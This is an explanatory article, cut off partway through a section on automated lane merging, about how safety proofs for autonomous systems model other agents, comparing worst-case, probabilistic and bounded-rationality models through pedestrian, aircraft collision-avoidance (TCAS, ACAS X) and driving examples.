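# Worst-case and probabilistic models of other agents in safety verification

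## What it means to put another agent into a safety proof

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system will not cause some defined harm, or will cause it with at most a stated probability. Such proofs come from formal verification, a branch of computer science that developed around circuits and software. When a system shares its surroundings with other agents, whether people or machines, its proof also needs an assumption about what they may do. For example, whether a car can pass a crossing safely depends partly on what the pedestrians do.

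Designers have two ways to state that assumption. A worst-case model lists the actions open to the other agent and assumes it takes the one that is worst for safety. A behavioural model assigns each action a probability, usually estimated from data. The worst-case model gives guarantees that hold whichever of the listed actions the agent takes, but they are often too weak to act on. The behavioural model gives usable numbers, but they are only as accurate as the model. Compromises include ranges of probabilities, models of people who choose imperfectly, and budgets that cap how many agents may depart from expected behaviour.

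### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual procedure. A verifier takes a model of the system, S, a model of its environment, E, and a property, Φ, and determines whether S satisfies Φ in E, typically giving a counterexample if it does not. Other agents are part of E. In the field's classic successes, such as device drivers, E was easy to model because the interface was narrow and engineers could let the environment do anything that a few logical constraints permitted, including things it would never do in practice. For a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and Seshia and colleagues expected such a permissive model to raise too many false alarms to be useful. They also had reservations about learning a model of human drivers from data, because such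 a model depends on the quality of the data and on the features that the designer thought to include.

Guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals, is divided into similar parts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) brought these proposals under one definition. The *world model* is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, including other agents. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

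The formal version shows where the other agents enter the proof. A policy π is the rule by which the AI system picks its actions from what it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ gives each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the highest probability that somebody gets hurt, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the number falls in a permissible range, such as below one in a million.

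The set of distributions that m returns determines what the other agents may do. If the set holds a single distribution, m is an ordinary probabilistic model and the other agents act randomly with fixed probabilities. If it holds every distribution over the physically possible next states, they may do anything physically possible, and the verifier has to account for the worst case. Most compromises use a set between these two.

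Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a single probability distribution can adequately model human behaviour. They question whether anyone could build a model that is both highly accurate and interpretable, not least because such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. The model has to be interpretable so that human auditors can check the assumptions on which the proof rests. They propose *nondeterminism* instead, which means listing an agent's possible choices without giving them probabilities. The world model specifies a set of behaviours for each person, any of which may itself involve chance, and the verifier must prove that the specification holds for every combination of behaviours drawn from those sets. An auditor can read an assumption such as "no pedestrian moves faster than eight metres a second" and judge whether it is true, but the proof must then cover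 all behaviour the assumption allows, including people sprinting at the car.

They also answer the objection that the world is too complex for any model to be good enough. If an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, they argue, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be right, but it shows only that an accurate model could exist somewhere inside a machine, and auditors need one they can read. They also reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, that is about 0.90. This bound falls rather quickly as the number of steps grows, and somebody still has to justify ε.

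### Free choices and chance

Unlike a random event such as a fair coin flip, a nondeterministic choice in this sense has no probability, and the proof must hold for every possible outcome. Much of the literature describes this as the difference between Bayesian uncertainty, where one can give odds, and Knightian uncertainty, where one cannot.

Monniaux's *An Abstract Monte-Carlo Method for the Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* uses a photocopier to show why one might decline to assign probabilities to a person's actions. An action's low frequency in past data is poor protection against someone with a reason to take it. The copier's control program must cope with sensors that fail at realistic, known rates and with users who press keys. Suppose the user is also modeled as random, with a probability under 1% of pressing the C key while the machine handles a double-sided document. If some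 unlikely combination of keys upsets the count of copies, the fault will have a negligible probability in the model, but certain users will find the combination and press it deliberately to get free copies.

Monniaux therefore splits the program's inputs. Those in a set X, such as sensor faults, follow a known distribution μ; those in a set Y, such as keystrokes, merely lie somewhere in Y. The quantity to bound is

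μ{x : some y in Y leads to failure},

the probability that chance produces a situation from which the user could cause a failure. This treats the user as someone who sees the faults before choosing a key, so it errs on the safe side. Markov decision processes, step-by-step models that combine free choices with chance outcomes, spread the same split over time, and *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) lists interaction with an adversarial environment among the uses of their free choices.

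The largest attempt to build general tools on this basis is a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) called for a modelling language that holds Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty in one framework, and for AI systems that search for the worst way to resolve the nondeterministic variables. In the restated thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that the programme has since cancelled its machine-learning strand, moved £18 million into tooling and chosen cybersecurity as its initial application. It still aims to accommodate both kinds of uncertainty.

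### Ten pedestrians at a kerb

Suppose ten pedestrians stand at a kerb as a driverless car approaches. The car can avoid one person who steps out, but not two. What bound can a verifier prove on the probability of a collision during one approach?

With no constraint on the pedestrians, the bound is 1, because the model allows two people to step out together and the proof has to cover that case.

Now take a behavioural model. Counts at similar kerbs show that one pedestrian in a thousand steps out, and the modeller assumes that the ten act independently. With p = 0.001, the probability that at least two step out is

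1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9 ≈ 0.000045,

or about one approach in 22,000. Nearly all of it comes from the 45 possible pairs, each of which has a chance of about one in a million.

A guarantee is *sound* if it holds whenever the agents' real behaviour lies within what the model allows. It is *vacuous* if it is true but useless. The bound of 1 is sound for anything that pedestrians can do, but it is vacuous, as is a proof that the car is safe provided it never moves. The bound of 0.000045 is useful, but it is sound only for pedestrians who step out independently and no more often than one time in a thousand. A more careful verifier cannot extend it to other pedestrians. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof concise enough that humans can read and check it. A sound bound on the probability of failure earns a 9. A verifier of that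 grade could still certify 0.000045 for a car that hits people much more often, because the grade covers how the bound is derived from the model, and the model's accuracy about real pedestrians needs separate support.

That step can easily fail at the kerb. Suppose the ten pedestrians are five couples, and each couple either steps out together, with probability 0.001, or stays put. Every individual still steps out one time in a thousand, so a survey of individuals would give the same rate as before. But a single decision now puts two people in the road. The risk is 1 − 0.999^5 ≈ 0.005, or one approach in 200, about 110 times the figure under independence.

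### Ranges, types and budgets

Suppose the modeller knows only that each pedestrian's probability of stepping out is at most 0.01. The model then contains an *uncertainty set*, a range of possible probabilities, and the guarantee must hold for every one of them. A higher chance of stepping out always raises the risk, so the worst case in the set has all ten pedestrians at 0.01, which gives a bound on the risk of about 0.0043.

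Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, would separate two kinds of uncertainty here. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in what a pedestrian does, and epistemic uncertainty is the modeller's ignorance of the probabilities. They hold that ordinary Markov decision processes handle the first adequately but do not handle the second robustly. The remedy for these models is to replace each exact probability with an uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys this technique, and *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) extends it to games between several agents.

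In statistics, a set of distributions is called a credal set, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that such sets are typically convex, meaning that a mixture of two members is also a member. Mixtures are common at kerbs. Suppose that a bus pulls in across the road on one approach in ten and each pedestrian then steps out with probability 0.01, while nobody moves on the other nine approaches. The individual rate is still 0.001, but the risk is about 0.00043, nearly ten times the independent figure, because people now tend to step out on the same occasions. The bound of 0.0043 covers this case, since the risk of a mixture is an average of risks that each lie under the bound.

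The bound of 0.0043 does not cover the couples, whose risk is 0.005, even though it allows for ten times their individual rate. The modeller added margin to how often people step out, when it was needed for the dependence between their choices. Markov's inequality gives a bound without assuming independence, because it limits the probability that a count reaches two to half the count's expected value. At a rate of 0.001, the expected number of people in the road is 0.01, so the risk is at most 0.005 however the pedestrians coordinate. The couples almost reach that limit. If the rate may be as high as 0.01, the limit is 0.05, which is sound for a very wide class of pedestrians but probably too high for anyone to license the car.

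Another way to build the set is by type of person. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, which deals with what one agent can learn about another's inputs, observes that often nobody knows a single distribution for those inputs, since a teenager's is unlikely to match an adult's. It lets an adversary choose the type and gives each type a known distribution. A kerb model of this sort might contain solitary commuters, couples, and a school party in which all ten move together with probability 0.001. Two people are enough for a collision, so the other eight children add nothing to its probability. The school party therefore gives a risk of 0.001, which makes the couples the worst type.

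Instead of using the probability that each person steps out, a proof can set a budget, which is a limit on how many do. Suppose the budget allows any one of the ten people to step out. Since the car can avoid one person, it is certain to be safe as long as the limit holds. If two people step out, the proof no longer guarantees safety, and it doesn't give a probability of safety either.

A probability model can justify a budget. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that when the distribution is known, a risk-neutral agent needs all of it, while a risk-averse agent loses nothing by planning for the worst case in a prediction set (a set of outcomes likely enough to contain the true one). In the independent kerb model, the set "nobody or one person steps out" has probability 0.99996. A designer who tolerates one failure in 10,000 approaches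 could therefore plan for the worst case in that set, which is the same as using a budget of one. With five couples, the set has probability 0.995, and the risk is fifty times what the designer tolerates.

Evidence should decide between these models, but it is often hard to get. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a priority and describes them as still challenging to construct. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) states that realistic settings with several players have no ground-truth model against which to validate a candidate. People also react to the system under test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that has driven a million safe miles, a record that might stop being a guide if human drivers grew used to such vehicles and drove more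 aggressively around them. Likewise, the rate of 0.001 in the kerb example comes from people who faced ordinary drivers, and pedestrians who learn that the new car always brakes have less reason to wait.

Seshia and colleagues recommend that designers choose assumptions the system can monitor as it runs, so that it can detect when the proof no longer applies. This helps if the assumption fails long enough before the harm for the system to respond. If a proof assumes that only one person will be in the road, a car that checks for a second person will detect the violation too late to act. Checking for people holding hands, who may step out together, would be less exact but more useful, because the car could respond before they enter the road.

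### People who usually choose well

So far the rate of 0.001 has come from counting. A modeller may instead derive it from what the pedestrian wants. The most common formula for doing so is *quantal response*, or noisy rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but worse ones are never ruled out:

P(a) ∝ exp(λ · u(a)).

Here u(a) is the utility of action a to the person choosing. Dividing by the sum of the same expression over all available actions turns the weights into probabilities. The parameter λ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At λ = 0 the person chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1.

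The idea that people choose noisily goes back to experiments in which they compared two lights or two sounds, and made more mistakes the closer the two were in intensity. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought it into game theory with an equilibrium in which players choose noisily and assume that others do too. In the model, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) emphasize in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, players are less likely to make an error the more it lowers their payoff, but every action keeps a positive probability. So if some combination of actions leads to harm, a safety proof that uses this model can show that the harm is improbable but cannot rule it out.

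Suppose a pedestrian values waiting at the kerb 2 units more than stepping out. The formula then gives stepping out a probability of 1/(1 + e^(2λ)). If the ten pedestrians choose independently, we can calculate the risk to the car as before.

| λ | Probability that one pedestrian steps out | Risk that two or more of ten do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.00027 |
| 5 | 0.000045 | 0.00000009 |

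(The 0.000045 here is the chance that one person errs, and it matches the earlier figure only by coincidence.) Between λ = 3 and λ = 5, the individual probability falls by a factor of about 54 and the risk by a factor of about 2,900, because a collision requires two errors and the risk is therefore roughly proportional to the square of the individual probability. A smaller mistake in λ also matters. The counted rate of 0.001 corresponds to λ ≈ 3.45, and a pedestrian whose true λ is half a unit lower is nearly three times as likely to step out, which makes the risk about seven times as large.

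λ is also hard to measure. It enters the formula only as a multiplier of utility, so a person with λ = 3 and a utility difference of 2 behaves exactly like one with λ = 6 and a difference of 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which covers training AI systems on human judgements, reports that researchers cannot identify the parameter without a calibration reward function, which in effect means already knowing the utilities in some case. In that field the formula is called Boltzmann rationality, with β in place of λ, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model of human decision-making. Researchers usually treat β as a single fixed number, but the paper proposes varying it with the expected reliability of each judgement. The same approach seems appropriate for a pedestrian who is looking at a phone.

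One principled argument for the formula, mentioned in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), is that it has the maximum entropy of any distribution matching certain constraints from observed behaviour, which roughly means it assumes the least. The same paper argues for using richer models of bounded rationality instead. The maximum-entropy argument is a good reason to use the formula for ordinary conduct. But a safety proof depends on rare actions, for which there are few observations, so their estimated probabilities come mostly from the formula's exponential shape.

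Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok raised a related objection in economics in 2008, arguing that quantal response equilibrium can rationalise any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game. Goeree and colleagues reply that this holds only for the most general version, in which the random disturbances to a player's payoffs may depend on one another or differ in distribution from action to action. If the disturbances are independent and identically distributed, the theory makes predictions that experiments can refute. The reply seems correct, but it means the theory gets its predictive power from an assumption about errors, and a risk bound derived from the theory depends on that assumption too.

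A modeller can include some of this uncertainty in the proof by treating λ as an unknown within an interval. If λ may lie anywhere from 3 to 5, the bound on the risk is its value at λ = 3, which is 0.00027. That bound is sound for ten pedestrians who decide independently. But two people who cross arm in arm make a single noisy choice together, and with five such couples at λ = 3 the risk rises to about 0.012.

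## Two aircraft on a collision course

Pilots and air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart nearly all the time. As a backup, large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, which tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The system does not fly the aircraft, so showing that it works requires assumptions about both the pilot of the other aircraft, which engineers call the *intruder*, and the pilot who receives the advice, who may follow it late, weakly or not at all.

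Researchers have applied both behavioural and worst-case models to this problem, partly to the same piece of software. They agree that the harm is a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

The established system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how it chooses its advice. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate the time until the aircraft are closest and the distance between them at that moment. If both are small, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot waits five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g, the acceleration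 due to gravity. TCAS picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest rate that gives enough. The instruction to the pilot, called a *resolution advisory*, is always vertical. When both aircraft carry TCAS, they exchange messages so that their advisories do not conflict.

This design predicts one future for each aircraft. Its engineers wrote many rules by hand to allow for other futures, but they did not foresee every case. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one pilot to climb and the other to descend. The second pilot followed the advisory, but the first also descended, on an air traffic controller's instructions. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, TCAS could have prevented the collision by telling the second pilot to climb instead, but its logic did not allow that reversal. Engineers later modified TCAS to handle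 that situation.

### How ACAS X computes its advice

ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's planned successor to TCAS, replaces most of TCAS's rules with a table. For each combination of positions, speeds and current advisory, the table gives the expected penalty for every advisory the system could issue next. Once a second, the system estimates where the aircraft are, looks up the penalties and picks the option with the lowest one.

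*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) describes an early version as a Markov decision process in which the system chooses advisories and chance determines how the aircraft move. The penalty is 1 for a near collision, 0.01 for a first alert, 0.009 for strengthening an advisory and 0.01 for reversing one. Each second without an alert earns a reward of one millionth. Leaving aside later advisories, an alert is therefore worth issuing only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than about one percentage point.

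The computation, known as dynamic programming, starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet and works backwards. At that moment the cost is 1 if they are within 100 feet vertically and 0 otherwise. With k seconds to go, the cost of taking action a in situation s is

J_k(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · min J_{k−1}(s′, a′).

C is the penalty for the action itself, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that it leads to situation s′ a second later. The sum runs over all situations s′, and the minimum corresponds to the best next action a′ in each. This accounts for every possible pair of flight paths without listing them. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that there are more paths than particles in the universe, and that the computation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

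T represents the behavior of both pilots. The intruder receives random vertical accelerations with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. Its pilot has no plan and does not reason about the other pilot, unlike people in the level-k models used for traffic. If the accelerations are independent from one second to the next, they mostly cancel, and the intruder's vertical speed typically changes by 3√10, or about 9.5 feet per second, over ten seconds. A pilot who accelerates steadily at 3 feet per second squared in one direction changes it by 30 feet per second in the same time. Under the model, a change at least that large in that direction has a probability of about 0.0008, although an ordinary climb could easily begin this way. The system partly compensates by remeasuring the intruder's vertical speed every second.

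The model of the advised pilot affects the table just as directly. Kochenderfer and colleagues show a simplified table for pilots who take exactly five seconds to respond. It never recommends an alert less than five seconds before a potential collision, because the pilot could not respond in time. If the model allows for some pilots responding at once, late alerts become worthwhile.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer gave the pilot a 1/6 chance of responding as soon as the first advisory appears and the same chance at each following second. The average delay is five seconds, as in TCAS, but about 16% of pilots have still not responded after ten chances. When the advisory changes, the chance becomes 1/4 per second. In the "linear" version of the model, the pilot ignores all advice until responding to the change. In the "quadratic" version, a pilot who was obeying the old advisory may continue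 to follow it during that time, which is dangerous if the new one points the other way. The names refer to how the number of response states grows with the number of advisories. Since the system cannot observe the pilot's intentions, it infers them from the aircraft's vertical speed using Bayes' rule.

### Testing a table on the wrong pilot

Early in this line of work, *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) raised the concern that a table may perform badly if the model used to compute it is wrong. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer measured the effect of errors in the pilot model. They computed one table for each of the two probabilistic pilots and one for a deterministic pilot, who responds to every alert in the same way. They then simulated half a million encounters with each table, and with TCAS, for each kind of pilot.

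Near collisions are too rare for recordings to fill such a test, so the encounters came from an *encounter model*, a statistical model of how aircraft approach each other that researchers had fitted to nine months of radar data. The intruders in the test therefore did not simply follow the random accelerations assumed in the tables.

| Advice from | Deterministic pilot | Quadratic pilot | Linear pilot |
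|---|---|---|---|
| Table for deterministic pilot | 5.8 | 9.3 | 14.0 |
| Table for quadratic pilot | 7.3 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| Table for linear pilot | 5.9 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 20.6 | 26.9 |

The entries are near collisions per 100,000 encounters. With the table designed for the deterministic pilot, replacing that pilot with the linear one raised the rate from 5.8 to 14.0, an increase of 142%. Part of this increase occurs because a less reliable pilot is harder to protect with any table. Even the table designed for the linear pilot had a rate of 7.2 with that pilot, 24% above 5.8. The wrong model accounts for the rest, nearly doubling the rate from 7.2 to 14.0.

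When the pilot was reliable, planning for the less reliable pilot raised the near-collision rate only from 5.8 to 5.9, and the share of encounters with alerts from 11.5% to 12.9%. The standard errors average about a tenth of the estimates, so the small differences between the linear and quadratic tables should be given little weight. The difference from TCAS is much larger, and even the table with the wrong pilot model had about half as many near collisions as TCAS did with the same pilot.

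### Who ignores the advice, and when

The 1/6 in these models was chosen to give an average delay of five seconds. Londner and Moss (2018), in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, studied pilots' actual responses in 80,955 encounters that US radars recorded between 2008 and 2016, in which the first TCAS advisory was a climb or a descent. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds, although the advised rate is 1,500 feet per minute.

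Overall compliance was 56%, but it varied widely with the situation. It was about 4% in the second most common type of encounter, which made up 9% of the data. In these encounters, an aircraft was descending towards one of two parallel runways, another aircraft was less than a nautical mile away, and TCAS issued an instruction to climb. Complying would usually have meant abandoning the landing, often because of an aircraft the pilot could see. When pilots in much the same position were instructed to descend, compliance was 99.98%. Their aircraft were already descending at 500 feet per minute or more, so they met the definition of compliance by continuing to land. Compliance in these data therefore partly measures whether the instruction matched what the pilot was going to do anyway.

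Ignoring an advisory can be safe. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US advisories went to aircraft that were safely separated by the standard 500 feet of altitude. US crews may decline an advisory when they can see the intruder and keep clear of it.

To find out whether the variation matters for safety, Londner and Moss used a Bayesian network, a graph of which variables depend on which. Five features of an encounter predicted compliance, such as whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's vertical direction. They put these predictions into simulations of nearly four million encounters and compared *risk ratios*. A risk ratio is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it, so a ratio of 0.1 means the system removes nine tenths of the risk.

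In one set of simulations, every pilot had a 66% probability of complying. In another, the probability varied by encounter and averaged 66%. Varying the probability raised the risk ratio by 21% when both aircraft had TCAS and by 11% when only one did. The simulated encounters included no parallel approaches, so the 4% figure does not affect this result.

The reason is a correlation. Let b be the benefit of complying in a given encounter, meaning the amount by which it lowers the probability of a near collision, and let q be the probability that the pilot complies. If only one aircraft has TCAS, the system removes an average risk of

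E[qb] = E[q] · E[b] + Cov(q, b).

A calculation that uses a flat compliance rate multiplies average compliance by the average benefit of complying and omits the covariance between the two. If pilots comply less where complying would help more, the covariance is negative, and the calculation overstates how much TCAS reduces risk.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of encounter, with near-collision probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and that complying removes the risk entirely. Pilots comply 82% of the time in the milder kind and 50% in the more dangerous one, for an average of 66%. The true remaining risk is the average of 0.018 and 0.25, or 0.134. Assuming 66% compliance in both kinds gives 0.34 × 0.3 = 0.102, so the true risk is 31% higher than this estimate. The mistake resembles the one about the couples at the kerb, where the survey's average was right but didn't show how the choices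 were correlated.

The 21% may be too high, for a reason that Londner and Moss discuss. In the simulations, the encounters with the greatest benefit were typically head-on and level, and the pilot had to respond to avoid a collision. The compliance rates for these encounters came from radar encounters with the same five features, but some of those were routine procedures, such as parallel departures, in which the pilot probably saw the other aircraft and was right to ignore the advice. Pilots in real danger might comply more. Some combinations of features never occurred in the radar data, and for those the model used its starting assumption of 50% compliance. Even so, a flat rate is accurate only if compliance and benefit are uncorrelated.

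### Safe regions

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the developers of ACAS X to apply worst-case methods while the system was being developed. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015) computes a *safe region* for each advisory. This is a set of positions and speeds from which no near collision can follow if the pilot obeys within stated limits. The pilot may take up to a set delay to react, must then accelerate at a quarter of g or more towards the advised rate, and may do more than the advisory requires. The proof covers every response within these limits, but it assumes that the pilot obeys and that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.

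Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. The weakest obedient response is to accelerate at a quarter of g, about 8 feet per second squared, and then to climb steadily at 25. Starting from a vertical speed v below 25, the aircraft has gained a height of

25t − (25 − v)² / 16

feet after t seconds, once it has reached the steady climb. Every other obedient pilot is at or above this path. If the intruder stays more than 100 feet below the path whenever it is within 500 feet horizontally, the advisory is safe for all of them. Jeannin and colleagues checked the general proof with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

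The formula also shows that a guarantee covering more pilot behaviour requires an earlier alert. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on in level flight at the same altitude. A pilot who reacts at once needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, and one who first flies level for five seconds needs 10.6. Jeannin and colleagues let the pilot accelerate vertically at up to a third of g during the delay. In the worst case, the pilot dives for five seconds before starting to climb, and needs about 30 seconds in all. Covering this case requires an alert nearly three times as early as covering only a pilot who flies level during the delay.

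Jeannin and colleagues used the regions to check the ACAS X table, then in its 13th version, at all 648.6 billion grid points. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the safety condition but another advisory met it. Assuming a three-second delay, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the points. The other 97.7% includes points at which no advisory met the condition, so it is not the share of safe advice.

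In one counterexample, the own aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If neither changes course, they swap altitudes and pass about 1,000 feet apart. The table advises "do not climb". A pilot who obeys levels off near the altitude the intruder is about to reach, and about 20 seconds later the two aircraft are 67 feet apart vertically. The main cause was a poor estimate of the time until the aircraft met, and the developers began to improve the component that produces this estimate.

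Many other counterexamples were harmless. To avoid disturbing the pilot, ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary, but the proof had assumed that the pilot would follow the initial advisory forever. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore defined a weaker condition, under which an advisory is *safeable* if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. The counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on what the pilot might do.

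Both ends of that range assume that the pilot starts to follow the initial advisory after five seconds and a corrected one after seven. The count is 32 million if the pilot hardly accelerates before responding, and 899 million if the pilot may accelerate at up to half of g. Changing the assumed acceleration therefore changed the number of apparent faults in the same table 28-fold, and Jeannin and colleagues say that such extreme acceleration may be unrealistic. A worst-case analysis needs no probabilities, but the analyst still has to decide how badly a pilot might fly, and data on pilots would help with that too.

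The comparison also assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and it covers only the grid points, although ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. Simulation testing can find some of the same faults. The ACAS X team had independently used it to find a case much like the "do not climb" example.

### An intruder that manoeuvres freely

At Überlingen both pilots tried to avoid a collision, but their attempts interfered with each other. A model in which the intruder flies straight cannot represent this. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) replaces that model with a *hybrid game*, in which two players make separate decisions while their aircraft move continuously. A proof in such a game shows that the pilot has a winning strategy, meaning a way of flying that avoids a near collision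 whatever the intruder does within the rules.

In the basic version with vertical manoeuvres, the intruder may choose any vertical acceleration between −c and c and change it at any time. The pilot of the own aircraft must choose without knowing the intruder's choice, since ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. The winning strategy is to add c to the acceleration that would be enough against an intruder flying straight. If the advisory calls for an acceleration of a_lo, the pilot uses a_lo + c. Even if the intruder accelerates at its limit in the same direction, the relative acceleration is still at least a_lo, so the earlier safe region still applies, with all speeds measured relative to the intruder.

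This works only if the own aircraft can accelerate at a_lo + c. If a_lo is g/4 and the intruder can also accelerate at g/4, the own aircraft needs g/2, twice the acceleration expected of pilots following TCAS.

Without a limit on c, no such proof is possible. Suppose the aircraft will meet horizontally in T seconds and are now h feet apart in altitude, with equal vertical speeds. The intruder can copy every vertical acceleration of the own aircraft and add an extra 2h/T² towards it, which closes the gap at time T. For 1,000 feet and 20 seconds, the extra is only 5 feet per second squared, less than a sixth of g. With no limit on c, the intruder can do this for any h and T, so no advisory is safe when the aircraft are on course to meet horizontally. Any finite limit rules out some of these manoeuvres. If this extra is at most 5 feet per second squared, the intruder cannot close more than 1,000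 feet in 20 seconds, so greater separations are safe for that long.

In a separate model, Cleaveland and colleagues also allow the intruder to vary its horizontal closing speed up to a maximum, but not to turn round and chase the other aircraft. They also let the other aircraft's pilot use a tighter estimate of the intruder's acceleration and revise it if the intruder exceeds it. This places fewer demands on the pilot as long as the intruder stays within the estimate, but it requires some way to detect when the intruder exceeds it.

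These theorems show that a safe manoeuvre exists, but not that ACAS X will advise it. In the basic version, the pilot keeps accelerating at c even after reaching the target rate, and neither aircraft has a maximum climb rate. If c is 3 feet per second squared, the climb rate increases by 3,600 feet per minute in 20 seconds. The strongest ACAS X advisory asks for a climb rate of at least 2,500 feet per minute, so the proof may not cover a pilot who climbs no faster than that.

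### Validation and use

The evidence for ACAS X as a whole comes mostly from simulation. In tests that Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012, its risk ratio was 0.048, against 0.090 for TCAS, and it issued 40% fewer alerts. They used radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters, encounters generated from statistical models, and deliberately difficult cases, and they retuned the table after each round. But ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS on parallel approaches, because the model used to compute the table did not include them. Londner and Moss found that pilots were also least likely to obey a climb advisory in these encounters.

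RTCA, the organisation that drafts US avionics standards, published the standard for the airliner version of ACAS X in 2018, as document DO-385.

In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues proposed three ways to build the safe regions into the system. The designers could give unsafe advisories a prohibitive penalty when they compute the table, adjust the scores in flight, or add a final check that replaces an unsafe advisory with a safe one. With the final check, the probabilistic model would still choose among the safe advisories, so the system could keep most of its advantage in avoiding needless alerts. The guarantee would hold only if the pilot and intruder behave as the proof assumes and a safe advisory exists.

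Pilots may also comply with ACAS X at a different rate from the 56% that Londner and Moss measured, because their data come from pilots' responses to TCAS. Pilots who receive fewer needless alerts may take the remaining ones more seriously. If so, a table computed from TCAS data would assume too low a compliance rate, which the results of Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer suggest is less harmful than assuming too high a rate.

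## A car merging into traffic

A car is merging from the right-hand lane into the left-hand lane, where another car is approaching from behind. That car's driver may slow down and leave a gap, or accelerate and close it. ACAS X treats the intruder aircraft's accelerations as random, but a driver who sees a car edging across the lane marking usually reacts to it.

Althoff, Koschi, Pek and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich compute everything the other driver could lawfully do and ensure that the automated car always has a safe manoeuvre available. Other groups use models from behavioural economics, in which people think a few steps ahead about each other's choices.

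### Which behaviour to allow for

According to *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022), a collision is likely every few seconds if every other driver in dense traffic is trying to hit the automated car. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) gives the more ordinary example of a two-lane road, where an oncoming car can swerve across the centre line at any moment. If a safety proof had to cover everything physically possible, the automated car could never pass an oncoming one.

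Predicting only the most likely behaviour may leave the car with no escape if somebody does something else. Koschi's compromise is to predict every behaviour that is both physically possible and lawful, including emergency braking, full acceleration and rapid lane changes. The resulting guarantee, *legal safety*, means that the car does not collide with anyone who obeys the traffic rules in the model. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, from the company Mobileye, is another rule set of this kind.

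### From physics to traffic law

The software starts from the other car's position and speed, given as ranges because sensors are inexact. It then computes the car's *reachable set*, meaning every state the car could be in at a given future time. An exact calculation would take too long, so the software uses a simplified model of the car that can move more freely than a real one. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the simplified car can reach every position the real one can, plus some it can't. The predicted set is therefore larger than necessary but still sound.

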